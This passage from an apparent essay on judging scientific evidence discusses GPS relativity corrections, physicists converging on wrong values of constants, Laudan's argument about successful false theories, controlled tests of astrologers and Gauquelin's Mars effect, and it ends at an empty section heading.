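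Overall, a clock in orbit gains about 4.46 parts in ten billion, or 39 microseconds a day. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time. Before launch, engineers set each clock to run slow by this amount so that it keeps the right time in orbit (Ashby and Nelson, 2009, *The global positioning system, relativity, and extraterrestrial navigation*).

In 1977 the United States launched NTS-2, the first satellite to carry a cesium atomic clock. Its engineers were unsure how large a correction for relativity the clock would need, or whether it would run fast or slow. They built in a correction that could be switched on later and first ran the clock without it for about three weeks. The clock ran fast by 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of what general relativity predicted.

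The fact that GPS works is not enough to show that relativity is true, because engineers could have measured how much time the satellite clocks gain and corrected for it without any theory. Ground stations also send the satellites regular clock corrections, which can hide small mistakes. The original specification left out a small effect of the earth's rotation, about 30 metres a day, and nobody changed it for eight years.

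The better evidence is that physicists predicted the size of the gain, and that the same theory later explained a change engineers had not expected. Ashby and Nelson describe a "mysterious" jump in the clocks' rates whenever operators moved a satellite to a slightly different orbit. Around 2000, physicists traced the jump to relativity. Raising or lowering an orbit by 20 kilometres changes a clock's rate by a few parts in ten trillion, and engineers now correct for that too.

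### When measurements agree on the wrong value

Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence when each knows what the others found. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how physicists converged on the wrong speed of light. Albert Michelson's last measurement, which his collaborators finished after his death, drew on almost 3,000 observations and gave 299,774 kilometres per second, give or take 6. Other physicists used different methods and got 299,771 and 299,776. In 1942 Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776, give or take 4. The true figure is about 299,792.

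Birge later counted eight results, from six investigators using four methods, and found that they agreed about twice as well as their error estimates implied they should. Four methods would be unlikely to all have errors of similar size in the same direction by chance. Birge thought that physicists whose results were far from the accepted value looked for faults in their equipment and corrected them until they got close to it, then stopped looking.

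People who used the speed of light for other work helped expose the error. In the Second World War, the British guided bombers by timing radar signals, and their engineers found that the distances came out wrong unless they used a higher speed than the accepted one. In the United States, Carl Aslakson found a similar mismatch when he compared radar distances with ground surveys. After checking the equipment and the calculations, he worked backwards from the known distances to the speed of light as a last resort, and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair had independently analysed the same kind of mismatch for the Army Map Service, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s. At about the same time, the physicists Louis Essen and Erik Bergstrand were also getting higher values with new instruments.

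The charge of the electron is a more famous example. Robert Millikan measured it in 1913 by watching charged drops of oil, and his value was about 0.6% too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The physicist Richard Feynman said that later values rose gradually because experimenters looked hard for mistakes when they got a number well above Millikan's and less hard when they got one near it.

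SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values, which fit Feynman's story only loosely. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan measured 1.592, and the modern value is 1.602. An X-ray experiment gave 1.592 in 1928, but others gave 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931. The change looks more like a jump that came with a better method than a slow rise. By SciPython's account, only two experiments without oil drops seem tied to Millikan's value, and one of those has a margin of error that includes the modern value.

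Millikan's mistake spread to other results because physicists use the electron's charge to calculate them. As Scientific American explains, they can find Avogadro's number by dividing the charge on a mole of electrons by the charge on one. They can also find it from the density of a pure crystal and the spacing of its atoms, measured with X-rays. With Millikan's charge, the first calculation gives 6.06 × 10²³ instead of 6.02 × 10²³, so the two methods disagree. Physics Today's *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants* describes the constants as a tightly linked set, in which a change to one piece of data usually alters many values.

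Physicists have also been too confident in their error estimates. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found this for particle properties in a 1986 study that also covered seven other sets of measurements. Overcoming Bias reports that between 7% and 57% of the estimates in each set fell outside a range that should have contained 98% of them. Imitation need not be the cause, since experimenters can overlook a source of error without knowing anyone else's result. The better sign of imitation is the pattern Birge noticed, in which results agree more closely than their margins of error allow.

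By that standard, Perrin's evidence looks fairly sound. His values were more than 10% above Max Planck's, which was calculated from the light emitted by hot bodies. Einstein noticed the gap, suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of the grains, and asked for more experiments. The gap would not have existed if Perrin had been adjusting his results to match Planck's.

Physicists can also prevent imitation by hiding the answer from themselves. Isaac describes a measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, in which an outsider secretly altered the rate of the experiment's clock. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with a further hidden shift. They learned the true clock rate only after they had compared their results and decided to publish, so nobody could stop looking for errors because their result matched the expected number.

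These mistakes were small. The measured speed of light was off by about 0.006%, and correcting it did not overturn the idea that light has a speed. Outsiders have reason to be wary of the last digits of a measured constant, but much less reason to doubt the first few.

### Astrological rules

Astrologers also use their rules every day, and some regard this as a test. Charles Carter, a leading British astrologer, wrote in 1925 that "practical experiment" would soon convince the most sceptical. But using a rule tests it only if a false rule would cause trouble for the user, and reversed charts seem to please clients as much as real ones. If a false rule works as well in practice as a true one, centuries of use provide no evidence for either.

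Astrological doctrine is as unsettled as one would expect if nothing had been correcting it. Dean and Kelly report that after twenty centuries astrologers still do not agree on what a birth chart should contain, how to interpret it or what it should reveal. They quote two astrologers who called astrology "almost as confused as the earthly chaos it is supposed to clarify". In 25 studies of nearly 500 astrologers in total, the average agreement between those reading the same charts was about 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Psychologists generally want at least 0.8 before they apply a test to individuals.

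Part of the trouble is that many astrological rules rest on analogy, and analogies are easy to reverse. Mars is red, like blood, so it might mean war and misfortune, or it might mean life. The moon was male to the Babylonians and female to the Greeks. Dean and Kelly point out that astrologers have no immediate way to choose between opposite readings like these. Chemists, by contrast, can choose between two proposed boiling points by heating the liquid and measuring the temperature at which it boils.

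Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because Uranus was not where their calculations put it. Many astrologers now include Neptune in birth charts. If they are right that it matters, earlier astrologers left a relevant planet out of every chart without noticing.

Some astrologers defend the disagreement. Geoffrey Cornelius, a British teacher of astrology, sees chart reading as a kind of divination, in which the technique is a ritual that puts the astrologer in the right state of mind. On this view, all techniques can work, however much they conflict. Charles Harvey, another British astrologer, objected that this view protects astrology's confusions from criticism but leaves no way to improve astrology or explain how anyone discovered it. Harvey's objection seems right, and Thagard makes the same complaint about astrology's lack of progress.

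By 2003 researchers had carried out more than 500 empirical studies of astrology, but Dean and Kelly found that these had little effect on practice. Some astrologers may not know about the studies, since about 80% are missing from the main computerised indexes. Others do not think such studies matter. The astrologer Roy Alexander wrote of taking it "for granted that astrology works", whether or not scientists agree. Individual astrologers do drop rules they no longer believe in, but they have no agreed test that would oblige their colleagues to do the same, so the old rules survive beside the new ones.

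### Successful theories that were false

Scientists have also built on ideas that turned out to be false, some of which worked very well. This is a problem for the no-miracles argument, a popular argument in the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are at least close to the truth, is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were no electrons, for example, it would be astonishing that machines designed on the assumption that they exist work so well.

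Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of a dozen theories that scientists once considered successful and now think false. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off, and physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric. Doctors explained illness by an imbalance of four humours. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory that still seems to describe real things, there were half a dozen successful ones that do not.

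Laudan's best example is the ether. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in the ether implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. This sounded absurd, but others looked for the spot and found it. James Clerk Maxwell later remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Laudan adds that atomic theories of the time failed dismally by comparison. Someone in the 1840s who judged theories only by their success would have wrongly believed in the ether and doubted atoms.

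Some philosophers object to the way Laudan counts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one theory in 50 is true, true theories always succeed, and 5% of false ones succeed too. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 true ones and 49 false ones will then succeed. Success multiplies the odds that a theory is true by 20, even though most successful theories are false. Laudan's list is therefore compatible with success being good evidence, but in this example success alone is not enough reason to believe a particular theory.

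Another critic, Moti Mizrahi, collected 124 examples of theories, picked 40 at random and found that scientists still accept 72% of them. Laudan had not chosen his examples at random. But Mizrahi counted a theory as a survivor if scientists accept it today, and the dispute is about whether today's theories will last.

A more convincing reply is that scientists kept the parts of the old theories that had produced the successes. The mathematician Henri Poincaré made this point in 1900 about Fresnel, whose equations give how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism contains the same equations, but physicists now interpret them in terms of electric and magnetic fields instead of an ether. Structural realists think that science reveals only the relations such equations describe, not the nature of the things related.

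Kyle Stanford objects that this reply relies on hindsight. Philosophers look at an old theory, see which parts are still in use, and credit those parts with its success. Stathis Psillos answers that scientists can often identify the useful parts without knowing what will replace the theory. When Einstein set out to improve on Newton, he already knew that Newton's law of attraction explained most of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, 531 arcseconds per century. His theory had to reproduce that success and also explain the small remainder. Psillos is right about this case, but Stanford's worry still applies to anyone trying to decide which parts of a current theory will last.

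Observed effects are the findings least likely to be overturned. Light still makes a bright spot in the shadow of a disc, and anyone with a laser pointer and a ball bearing can see it.

### How much later use adds

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much all this adds to a single replication. The finding discussed earlier had a 53% probability of being true after the original study. A replication that might share the original's flaw raised this to 76%, and further repetition could not raise it above about 79%.

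Suppose researchers instead use the finding in later projects, each of which would fail 20% of the time if the finding were false and never if it were true. Each project is a much weaker test than a replication. But if their chances of exposing the error are independent, ten successful projects raise the probability that the finding is true to 91%, and thirty raise it to 99.9%. Some errors, though, might not show up in any of these projects. If a false finding has a 5% chance of containing such an error, the probability levels off at about 96%, however many projects succeed.

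That last assumption matters most for deep theories. An optician who designs a lens with Fresnel's equations will find out if the equations are wrong, because the image will be blurred or too dim. The optician would never have found out that there was no ether, because the lens works equally well without one. Thousands of good lenses are therefore strong evidence for the equations but almost none for the ether.

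An outsider can ask what would have gone wrong by now if a given scientific belief were false. A great deal would have gone wrong if scientists were mistaken about the boiling point of alcohol, the speed of light or the rate of a clock in orbit. The existence of atoms is also well supported, because we would not expect Perrin's estimates to agree if atoms did not exist. Theories about the underlying reality that the equations describe get much less support from everyday use, even when scientists agree on them.

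## What controlled tests of astrologers have found

Researchers have to test astrologers' rules under conditions where a false rule leads to countable mistakes, because daily use does not show whether those rules are true.

### Sun signs

Sun signs are the easiest part of astrology to test, because working them out takes only a date of birth. *Can astrological sun signs (or zodiac signs) predict facts about people's lives?* (2024) describes a study by Clearer Thinking, which also published Greenberg and Ferretti's test of full charts. Clearer Thinking asked 308 people about 37 aspects of their lives, including income, friendships, religion, promotions and time in prison. It then tried to predict each answer from the person's sun sign, and checked the predictions on people whose data it had not used to make them. Sun signs predicted none of the 37 aspects, but scores on a standard personality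 test predicted 22, so many of the outcomes were predictable.

A study of 308 people can miss tiny effects. Clearer Thinking says this one would not have shown whether Pisceans were 3% more likely than others to form deep emotional connections. Marriage records provide a much larger sample. Hi-News.ru's *Совместимость по знаку зодиака проверили на 10 миллионах браков* (2026) describes a 2007 study of more than ten million marriages, in which signs seemed to matter until the researchers looked more closely.

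Such results do not answer astrologers who read whole charts, so other researchers have tested those astrologers directly.

### Carlson's test

The physicist Shawn Carlson tried to design an experiment that both scientists and astrologers would accept. *Nature* published it in 1985. The version he submitted, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), explains the procedure in detail. His advisers came from the National Council for Geocosmic Research, an organisation that astrologers respect. They listed about 90 astrologers who had some background in psychology and a good reputation among their colleagues. Twenty-eight agreed to take part, though some later dropped out.

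For each natal chart, an astrologer received three profiles from the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 480 true-or-false items that scores people on 18 traits, such as dominance and sociability. One profile belonged to the owner of the chart, and the other two belonged to other participants chosen at random. The advisers chose this questionnaire because they thought its traits were closest to those an astrologer can see in a chart. Neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew which code number stood for which person.

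Someone guessing would pick the right profile a third of the time. The advisers predicted that the astrologers would do so at least half the time. Carlson decided in advance to reject either hypothesis only if the result was at least 2.5 standard deviations from it. The astrologers judged 116 charts and put the right profile first for 40 of them, or 34%. That is almost exactly what guessing would give, and 3.3 standard deviations below the prediction. The result is about 280 times more likely if the astrologers were guessing than if they could pick the right profile half the time.

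Carlson's result is weaker evidence against a small amount of skill. The 95% confidence interval for the astrologers' success rate runs from about 26% to 43%, so they might have done slightly better than chance.

In another part of the experiment, 83 people tried to pick the interpretation of their own chart from a set of three, and 28 succeeded, again 34%. Carlson drew no conclusion from this, because people could not reliably recognise their own questionnaire profile either. Of the 56 who tried, 25 chose correctly, and guessing would give about 19. A control group choosing among other people's profiles picked the supposedly correct one almost as often.

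McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, argue that this also undermines the main result. If people cannot recognise their own profile, the profiles may be too hard for anyone to interpret, and the astrologers may have failed for a reason unrelated to astrology. This is a good objection, and Carlson's data cannot rule it out.

### Ertel's reanalysis

The German psychologist Suitbert Ertel thought that Carlson's data slightly favoured the astrologers. In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009), he counted how often they had ranked the right profile first or second. They did so for 86 of the 116 charts, compared with about 77 expected from guessing (one-tailed p = 0.054). The astrologers had also rated how well each profile fitted the chart from 1 to 10, and Ertel found that the right profiles tended to get slightly higher ratings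 (p = 0.037).

Carlson had partly planned the first of these analyses. He intended to look at first and second choices together, and he did so indirectly by counting how often the right profile came last. It came last 28 times, when guessing would give 38. That is 2 standard deviations below expectation, which did not meet his threshold of 2.5. Ertel calls the result marginally significant because he uses the looser threshold that is usual in psychology. That threshold is a reasonable choice, but Ertel adopted it after the results were known, and the p-value of 0.054 narrowly misses it.

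The p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even the hypothesis that best fits the data, that astrologers put the right profile in their top two 74% of the time, makes 86 successes only about 4.6 times as probable as guessing does.

Ertel devised the second analysis long after Carlson had published. He pooled the ratings, which Carlson had analysed separately for first, second and third choices. He did not have the original data, so he read the numbers off Carlson's graphs, which show 306 ratings instead of the 348 in a complete set. The same astrologers judged the same charts in both analyses, so any luck in their rankings would probably have affected their ratings too, although Ertel describes the analyses as replications of each other. The astrologers were also no better when they were most confident, as only five of the 19 profiles they rated 9 or 10 were right.

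Ertel thinks his results make Carlson's negative verdict untenable, but not that they verify astrology. Carlson had written that the experiment "clearly refutes the astrological hypothesis". That conclusion is fair if the hypothesis is that astrologers can do what the advisers predicted, but too strong if the hypothesis covers every possible astrological skill. A new experiment could have tested for a weaker skill, using Ertel's analysis as its plan.

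### Tests with more information

McGrew and McFall tried to give astrologers everything they needed. They worked with the Indiana Federation of Astrologers, which agreed to cooperate only after a long negotiation. The federation drew up McGrew's horoscope, partly to check that he was sincere. Its members wrote 61 questions for the volunteers on topics such as hobbies, health problems, deaths in the family and favourite colours. They also asked for photographs, and they wanted the volunteers to be at least 30 because they thought younger people had not yet developed the mature personality that the chart describes.

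Six astrologers then tried to match 23 charts to 23 case files. A guesser would get one right on average, and an astrologer needed four to do significantly better. The six got between none and three right, with a median of one. A psychology student who was not an astrologer got three. The astrologers' average confidence in their answers was 73.5%, and they were hardly more confident when right. With only six astrologers, the study could easily have missed a weak skill, but it found no sign of the strong skill they believed they had.

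Dean and Kelly describe a similar test in the Netherlands, in which 44 astrologers tried to match seven people to their charts for a prize of 5,000 guilders. Half of them expected to get all seven right. The best got three, as did one person who was not an astrologer.

Dean had earlier given 45 astrologers an easier task. He chose people with extreme scores on a personality questionnaire and asked the astrologers to say from the charts whether each person was outgoing or reserved, or whether they were emotional or calm. Each astrologer made 240 judgements. The effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.01, so they were right about 50.5% of the time. Someone who knew only the subjects' ages could have been right about 57% of the time, because older people tend to be slightly calmer and more reserved.

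A student who was an astrology enthusiast helped to answer the objection to Carlson's test. The psychologist Vyse recalls that the student proposed a new test for her honours thesis and was willing to accept whatever it showed. In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 students two summaries from a personality questionnaire and two from computer-generated astrological charts. One summary in each pair was the student's own. According to Neuroskeptic (2012), in *Psychology vs Astrology*, about 80% recognised their own questionnaire summary, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but they could not tell which astrological summary was theirs.

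The students could therefore recognise a description of themselves, at least when it was based on answers they had given three weeks earlier. The astrologer Robert Currey, in a critique also called *Science versus the Stars*, objects that this was easy because the summary repeated what the student had said. He adds that 19-year-olds do not yet know themselves well, and that the computer left out the angles between planets, which some astrologers consider the most important part of a chart.

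The study was also too small to reliably detect a weak effect. If people really recognised their own astrological summary 55% of the time, a test of 52 students would give a significant result only about 14% of the time. Researchers would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

### People born minutes apart

Researchers can test astrology without relying on anyone's interpretation of a chart by comparing people born at almost the same time and place. Their charts are nearly identical, so if charts matter, these people should be more alike than other people are.

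The astrologers Peter Roberts and Helen Greengrass concluded from a study of 128 people that the closer together two people were born, the more likely they were to have very similar personalities. But the trend depended on very few cases. Among the pairs born closest together, four out of 98 were very similar, compared with two out of 121 among those born almost a day apart. When later researchers divided the pairs into groups of roughly equal size, the trend disappeared.

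Dean and Kelly report a much larger study, of 2,101 people born in London between 3 and 9 March 1958, on average 4.8 minutes apart. Dean used 110 measures that another research project had taken of these people at ages 11, 16 and 23, including test scores, height, teachers' ratings of anxiety and later occupation. For each measure, he calculated how strongly each person's result correlated with that of the next person born. The average correlation was −0.003. Five of the 110 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5.5.

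Dean also checked whether the method could detect a resemblance. When he altered the data so that every 25th person was identical to the next, the average correlation rose to 0.036, so the method could detect even an effect confined to a small minority of people.

McRitchie (2016), in *Clearing the Logjam in Astrological Research*, objects that Dean has never published the full study or shared the data. This is largely correct. In 2003 Dean and Kelly called the study "forthcoming" and gave only averages, without listing the 110 correlations. They later put two graphics about it in a web version of their paper, but McRitchie was still waiting for the full study in 2016.

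Dean has a reasonable explanation for not sharing the data. The data come from Britain's National Child Development Study, which makes researchers sign an agreement not to pass them on. A critic could apply for permission and repeat the calculation. Until someone does, outsiders have to take Dean's word for the result, and they should give it less weight than its size would otherwise justify.

Dean and Kelly also overstate their result when they say that the study is evidence against sun signs. Everyone in it was a Pisces. If Pisceans had a great deal in common, everyone in the list would share it, and the correlation between neighbours would still be zero. The study tests the parts of a chart that change within a week, such as the moon and the sign rising on the horizon. To test sun signs, Dean would have needed people born at other times of the year.

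### The average of forty studies

Dean and Kelly also combined more than forty studies in which astrologers matched charts to information about people. The studies involved nearly 700 astrologers and 1,150 charts. The average effect size was 0.051, equivalent to about 52.5% correct answers when guessing would give 50%. In ten other studies, nearly 300 people tried to recognise their own chart reading, and the average effect size was 0.002.

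Dean and Kelly report a p-value of 0.66 for the first average, which suggests that it could easily be due to chance. But they seem to have calculated this by dividing the average by the standard deviation of the individual studies, 0.118. Researchers usually divide by the standard error instead, which shrinks as the number of studies grows. With 40 studies the standard error is about 0.019, so the average is roughly 2.7 standard errors above zero, a result that chance alone would seldom produce.

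Publication bias could produce a positive average, and Dean and Kelly saw signs of such bias when they plotted the results. Some early successes also came from very small tests. In 1961 Vernon Clark reported that astrologers could match charts to case histories, but he typically used only ten charts, and later studies did not confirm the result. McRitchie objects that Dean's analyses mix good studies with bad ones and Western astrology with Chinese. That is a reason to distrust the average, whether or not it favours astrology. A large new test with published results and data is a better guide.

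### The 2024 test

For one such test, Greenberg and Ferretti asked astrologers what they would need to know about a person to identify that person's chart, and used the answers to question 12 volunteers. Participants saw dozens of facts about each volunteer, from education to childhood home life, and tried to pick the volunteer's natal chart out of five. The four decoys had the same birth year as the real chart, so participants could not use age as a clue. All five charts had different sun signs and different moon signs.

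The main analysis covered 152 people who had some experience with astrology and thought they would do better than chance. A guesser would get 2.4 of the 12 questions right on average. The astrologers averaged 2.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.29 to 2.70. The table compares their scores with the binomial distribution expected from 152 guessers.

| Correct answers | Chance for one guesser | Expected among 152 guessers | Astrologers |
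|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 10.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 20.6% | 31.3 | 31 |
| 2 | 28.3% | 43.1 | 35 |
| 3 | 23.6% | 35.9 | 43 |
| 4 | 13.3% | 20.2 | 26 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 8.1 | 9 |
| 6 or more | 1.9% | 2.9 | 0 |

No astrologer got more than five right, although about three out of 152 people guessing at random would be expected to. Greenberg and Ferretti offered $1,000 to the first person to get at least 11, which a guesser would manage about once in five million attempts. The five participants who called themselves world-class experts got 2.2 right on average, but afterwards they thought they had averaged 10.2.

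The astrologers also disagreed with each other. Two astrologers with the same level of experience chose the same chart 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The five world-class experts agreed most often, at 28%.

The test would easily have detected a useful skill. Greenberg and Ferretti had said that an average of four correct answers would be substantial evidence for astrology. With 152 people guessing independently, the standard error of the average is about 0.11, so an average of four would be about 14 standard errors above chance.

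That figure is somewhat too favorable, because all the astrologers judged the same 12 volunteers. If many of them shared a stereotype that happened to fit one of the decoys, they would all get that question wrong. If any two astrologers agree 22% of the time, the standard error rises to roughly 0.25. An average of four would still be more than six standard errors above chance, but the confidence interval widens to about 2.0 to 3.0, so the test does not rule out a success rate of up to about 25%.

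### Two groups that did better

Greenberg and Ferretti compared 20 types of astrology with guessing. Hellenistic astrology, which goes back to the ancient Greek world, did best. The 29 people who knew it averaged 2.9 correct answers. Considered on its own, this result has a one-tailed p-value of 0.018.

Someone could easily turn this result into a false finding by writing a paper about Hellenistic astrologers alone, claiming that the oldest methods are the most accurate, and never mentioning the other 19 groups. The paper would appear to report a successful test of a sensible hypothesis. But if everyone was guessing and the 20 groups were independent, at least one group would do this well about 30% of the time. To correct for the number of comparisons, Greenberg and Ferretti multiply the p-value by 20, which gives 0.36. Their results also include ten people with experience of Egyptian astrology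 who averaged only 1.6, but nobody takes this as evidence that Egyptian astrology makes people worse at reading charts.

A new study could test whether the Hellenistic result was luck. Researchers would name Hellenistic astrologers as the group in advance and recruit about 70 of them to judge 12 new people each. If their true average is 2.9 correct out of 12, the study would have a 90% chance of finding a significant result. A significant result would multiply the odds that the skill is real by about 18, and a nonsignificant one would divide them by almost ten.

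The most promising result came from the 17 participants whom Greenberg and Ferretti could confirm to be professional astrologers. They averaged 3.29 correct answers, or 27%, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.003. This analysis, included in the June 2025 version of the report at someone's request, was also chosen after the test. Allowing for the shared volunteers in the same rough way as before raises the p-value to about 0.01. The six professionals with the strongest credentials, such as having written a book on astrology, averaged only 2.83 correct answers.

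Greenberg and Ferretti recommend that any follow-up use only verified professionals and give them more volunteers to judge. A test with about 50 professionals, each judging 12 different people, would have a 90% chance of confirming a success rate of 27%, even at a strict significance threshold of 0.001. Nobody seems to have published such a test as of December 2026. Carlos Orsi's *What Science Says About Astrology*, published in May 2026, relies on the existing evidence. According to Wu Yishan's review, *星象学与科学的“恩怨”* (2026), the book concludes that astrologers' claims to predict events or offer deep psychological insight fail when researchers test them properly.

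### Astrologers' objections

Some astrologers think blind matching is the wrong task. *Why you can't test astrology using blind chart matches, Part II*, from See By Starlight, objects to a challenge with a $1,000 prize and 12 questions to answer in one or two hours. Its author, an astrologer, says most colleagues study a single chart for at least that long before seeing a client. The author also thinks a few sentences cannot capture a person, and that a right-or-wrong answer is too crude for something as complex as personality.

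The complaint about time is reasonable, but McGrew and McFall's astrologers spent 12 to 24 hours on their 23 charts and did no better. Greenberg and Ferretti provided far more than a few sentences about each person. Right-or-wrong answers lose information, but averaging many answers can still reveal a partial skill. An astrologer who noticed something relevant in one chart out of five would score well above chance over enough charts. Most participants in the 2024 test also found the task manageable, since 80% of those with astrological experience thought they had beaten chance when they finished.

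Astrologers' approval does not guarantee that a test is fair. According to Ertel, the astrologer Teresa Hamilton was one of Carlson's advisers and said he followed none of her suggestions. Hamilton also found that the three personality profiles were often very similar. This similarity would make the task harder, though a skilled astrologer should still have done better than chance on the sets that differed.

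Carlson's participants and the nearly 300 people in Dean and Kelly's ten studies judged descriptions drawn from charts and could not pick out their own. These tests used the same order as ordinary practice, in which the astrologer describes the client and the client judges the description. McRitchie prefers this order and argues that the matching tests examine the wrong people's skills. In McGrew and McFall's test, the volunteers described themselves and the astrologers judged the descriptions, although people often have flattering illusions about themselves.

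McRitchie is also inconsistent about matching. In *Support for astrology from Carlson experiment*, McRitchie describes Ertel's two p-values as "extraordinary results" in astrology's favour. Those results come from astrologers who matched charts to profiles based on people's answers to questions about themselves. If that task can provide evidence for astrology, it can also provide evidence against it.

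Another defence is that astrological effects appear only when all the parts of a chart work together. McRitchie's *Defense of Emergent Effects in Astrology Research* (2023) calls these effects "emergent" and criticises Dean and Kelly for ignoring them. The idea is coherent, since two factors can together have an effect that neither has alone. It would explain why studies of sun signs find nothing, but not why astrologers fail when they have the whole chart and can combine its parts however they like.

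A defender could still say that the pattern is there but astrologers are bad at seeing it, in which case a computer might do better. See By Starlight mentions a program by Vincent Godbout, an astrologer and former professor of mathematics, that matches charts to people automatically. This could be a good way to test whole charts, because a program applies the same rules every time. Godbout would have to fix the rules in advance and let sceptics run the program on people whose data had not been used to develop it. If it succeeded, astrologers would have evidence that the chart contains information about people, but they would still need to explain why they could not find it themselves.

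## The Mars effect, an astrological result that seemed to replicate

In 1955 the French psychologist Michel Gauquelin reported that sports champions tend to be born when Mars is at particular points in its daily path across the sky. Anyone can check this claim from birth records without reading a chart. It did better in tests than the astrologers had, and over the next twenty years several new groups of champions seemed to confirm it.

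### Two sectors out of twelve

Gauquelin criticized ordinary astrology. Ertel's *Update on the "Mars Effect"* describes how Gauquelin tested zodiac signs and other standard doctrines and found no evidence for them. The idea that seemed to survive his tests came from the astrologer Léon Lasson, who wrote in 1945 that prominent people are more often born just after a planet that suits their profession has risen or reached its highest point.

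Mars rises and sets every day, as the sun does. Gauquelin divided the time from rising to setting into six equal sectors, and the time from setting to rising into six more. The two key sectors are sector 1, which starts when Mars rises, and sector 4, which starts when it is highest. They would contain 16.7% of births if births were spread evenly across the twelve sectors, but the true base rate is about 17%, because Mars often appears near the sun and more babies arrive in the early morning than in the evening. Of the 2,088 champions Gauquelin had collected by 1970, 452 were born in the key sectors, or 21.6%. In *Report on the U.S. Test of the Gauquelins' "Mars Effect"*, the astronomer Dennis Rawlins puts the odds against this happening by chance at millions to one.

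Gauquelin had found the effect by comparing ten professions with ten "planets", including the sun and moon, in his 1955 book. Champions with Mars gave the strongest result. Nienhuys (2022), in *Gauquelin's Mars Effect*, reports that Gauquelin first counted 136 key-sector births among 570 champions, but only 125 among 567 when he republished the data on the same group in 1970. With a hundred combinations, at least one would show a surplus as large as the 1970 one by chance about 15% of the time. The 1955 result was therefore a good reason to test the idea, but the test had to use other champions.

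### The Belgian test and the base rate

A Belgian committee of sceptics, the Comité Para, began a test in 1967. It found that 119 of 535 champions (22.2%) were born with Mars in key sectors, about 3.2 standard errors above a base rate of 17%. This looked like a replication by people who did not want one, and Michel Gauquelin and his wife and collaborator, Françoise, presented it that way.

The replication was much less independent than it looked. *Is the "Mars Effect" Genuine?* (Kurtz, Nienhuys and Sandhu, 1997) points out that 205 of the 535 champions were already in Gauquelin's 1955 book. According to *The Mars Effect in Retrospect* (Nienhuys, 1997), Gauquelin also collected the birth data for the 473 French champions in the sample. The rest were Belgian footballers who had played for their country at least 20 times. The key-sector rate was 21% among players who met that cut-off and 12%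 among those who didn't. In 1997 Nienhuys and his co-authors wrote that nobody knew how the committee had arrived at the cut-off, but he now says that Gauquelin proposed it and already knew many of the players' Mars positions.

The committee rejected its own result for a different reason. It thought Gauquelin had miscalculated the base rate, because the times of day when babies were born had changed between 1872 and 1945. In 1976 the American statistician Marvin Zelen suggested checking this by looking up ordinary people born at about the same times and places as a sample of champions. If 22% of them were also born in key sectors, champions would not be unusual. The Gauquelins gathered 16,756 births to match 303 champions and found that 17.0% of the ordinary people were born in key sectors, so Gauquelin had been right about the base rate.

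The Zelen test could not show whether Gauquelin was right about champions, because it checked only the people they were compared with. Rawlins had warned the organisers beforehand that the test would come out in Gauquelin's favour even if something was wrong with his list of champions.

### Starting from scratch

Zelen, the philosopher Paul Kurtz and the astronomer George Abell then organised a test with American champions. Students working with Kurtz took names from five sports directories and requested birth records from every state that would release them. Rawlins then calculated the Mars positions. *Results of the U.S. Test of the "Mars Effect" Are Negative* (Kurtz, Zelen and Abell, 1980) reported that the effect did not appear. Of the 408 champions, 55 (13.5%) were born with Mars in key sectors, about 1.9 standard errors below the base rate.

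The births came in three batches because too few states replied at first and Kurtz's group widened the list. The key-sector rate was 19.5% in the first batch, 12% in the second and 7% in the third. The decline would be worrying if the group had known the Mars positions when choosing whom to add. Rawlins was by then quarrelling bitterly with all three organisers, but he vouched for the sample, writing that they could not have rigged it because they had not managed to calculate the positions themselves.

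Gauquelin offered to run a new European test under the Americans' control. He says they never answered, so he ran it alone and decided himself which champions were famous enough to count. In 1979 he reported that 106 of 432 champions were born in key sectors.

In 1982 a committee of French sceptics published a plan for another test, with Gauquelin's agreement. Its volunteers took 1,439 names from two sports dictionaries and obtained usable birth times for 1,120 people. They had also meant to gather a large control group, but were exhausted by then, so they estimated the base rate by shuffling the champions' birth dates, times and places. This gave 17.7%, compared with 18.7% (209 out of 1,120) for the champions.

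Even this sample included 291 people from the 1955 book. When Nienhuys later removed them, the small surplus disappeared. In the table, the base rate is 17% for the first three results and 17.7% for the last two.

| Test | Who gathered the births | In key sectors | Rate | Standard errors from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian, 1967–76 | Mostly Gauquelin | 119 of 535 | 22.2% | 3.2 above |
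| American, 1977–79 | Kurtz's group | 55 of 408 | 13.5% | 1.9 below |
| European, 1979 | Gauquelin | 106 of 432 | 24.5% | 4.2 above |
| French, 1982–96 | French sceptics | 209 of 1,120 | 18.7% | 0.8 above |
| French, without the 1955 champions | French sceptics | 146 of 829 | 17.6% | 0.1 below |

The Belgian result is about 125 times more probable if the true rate for champions is 22% than if it is 17%. This ratio holds only if the champions were new and nobody's choices depended on Mars. The American result is about 2,300 times more probable at the base rate of 17% than at 22%, and the French result for new champions is about 130 times more probable.

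### Twenty corrections out of twenty

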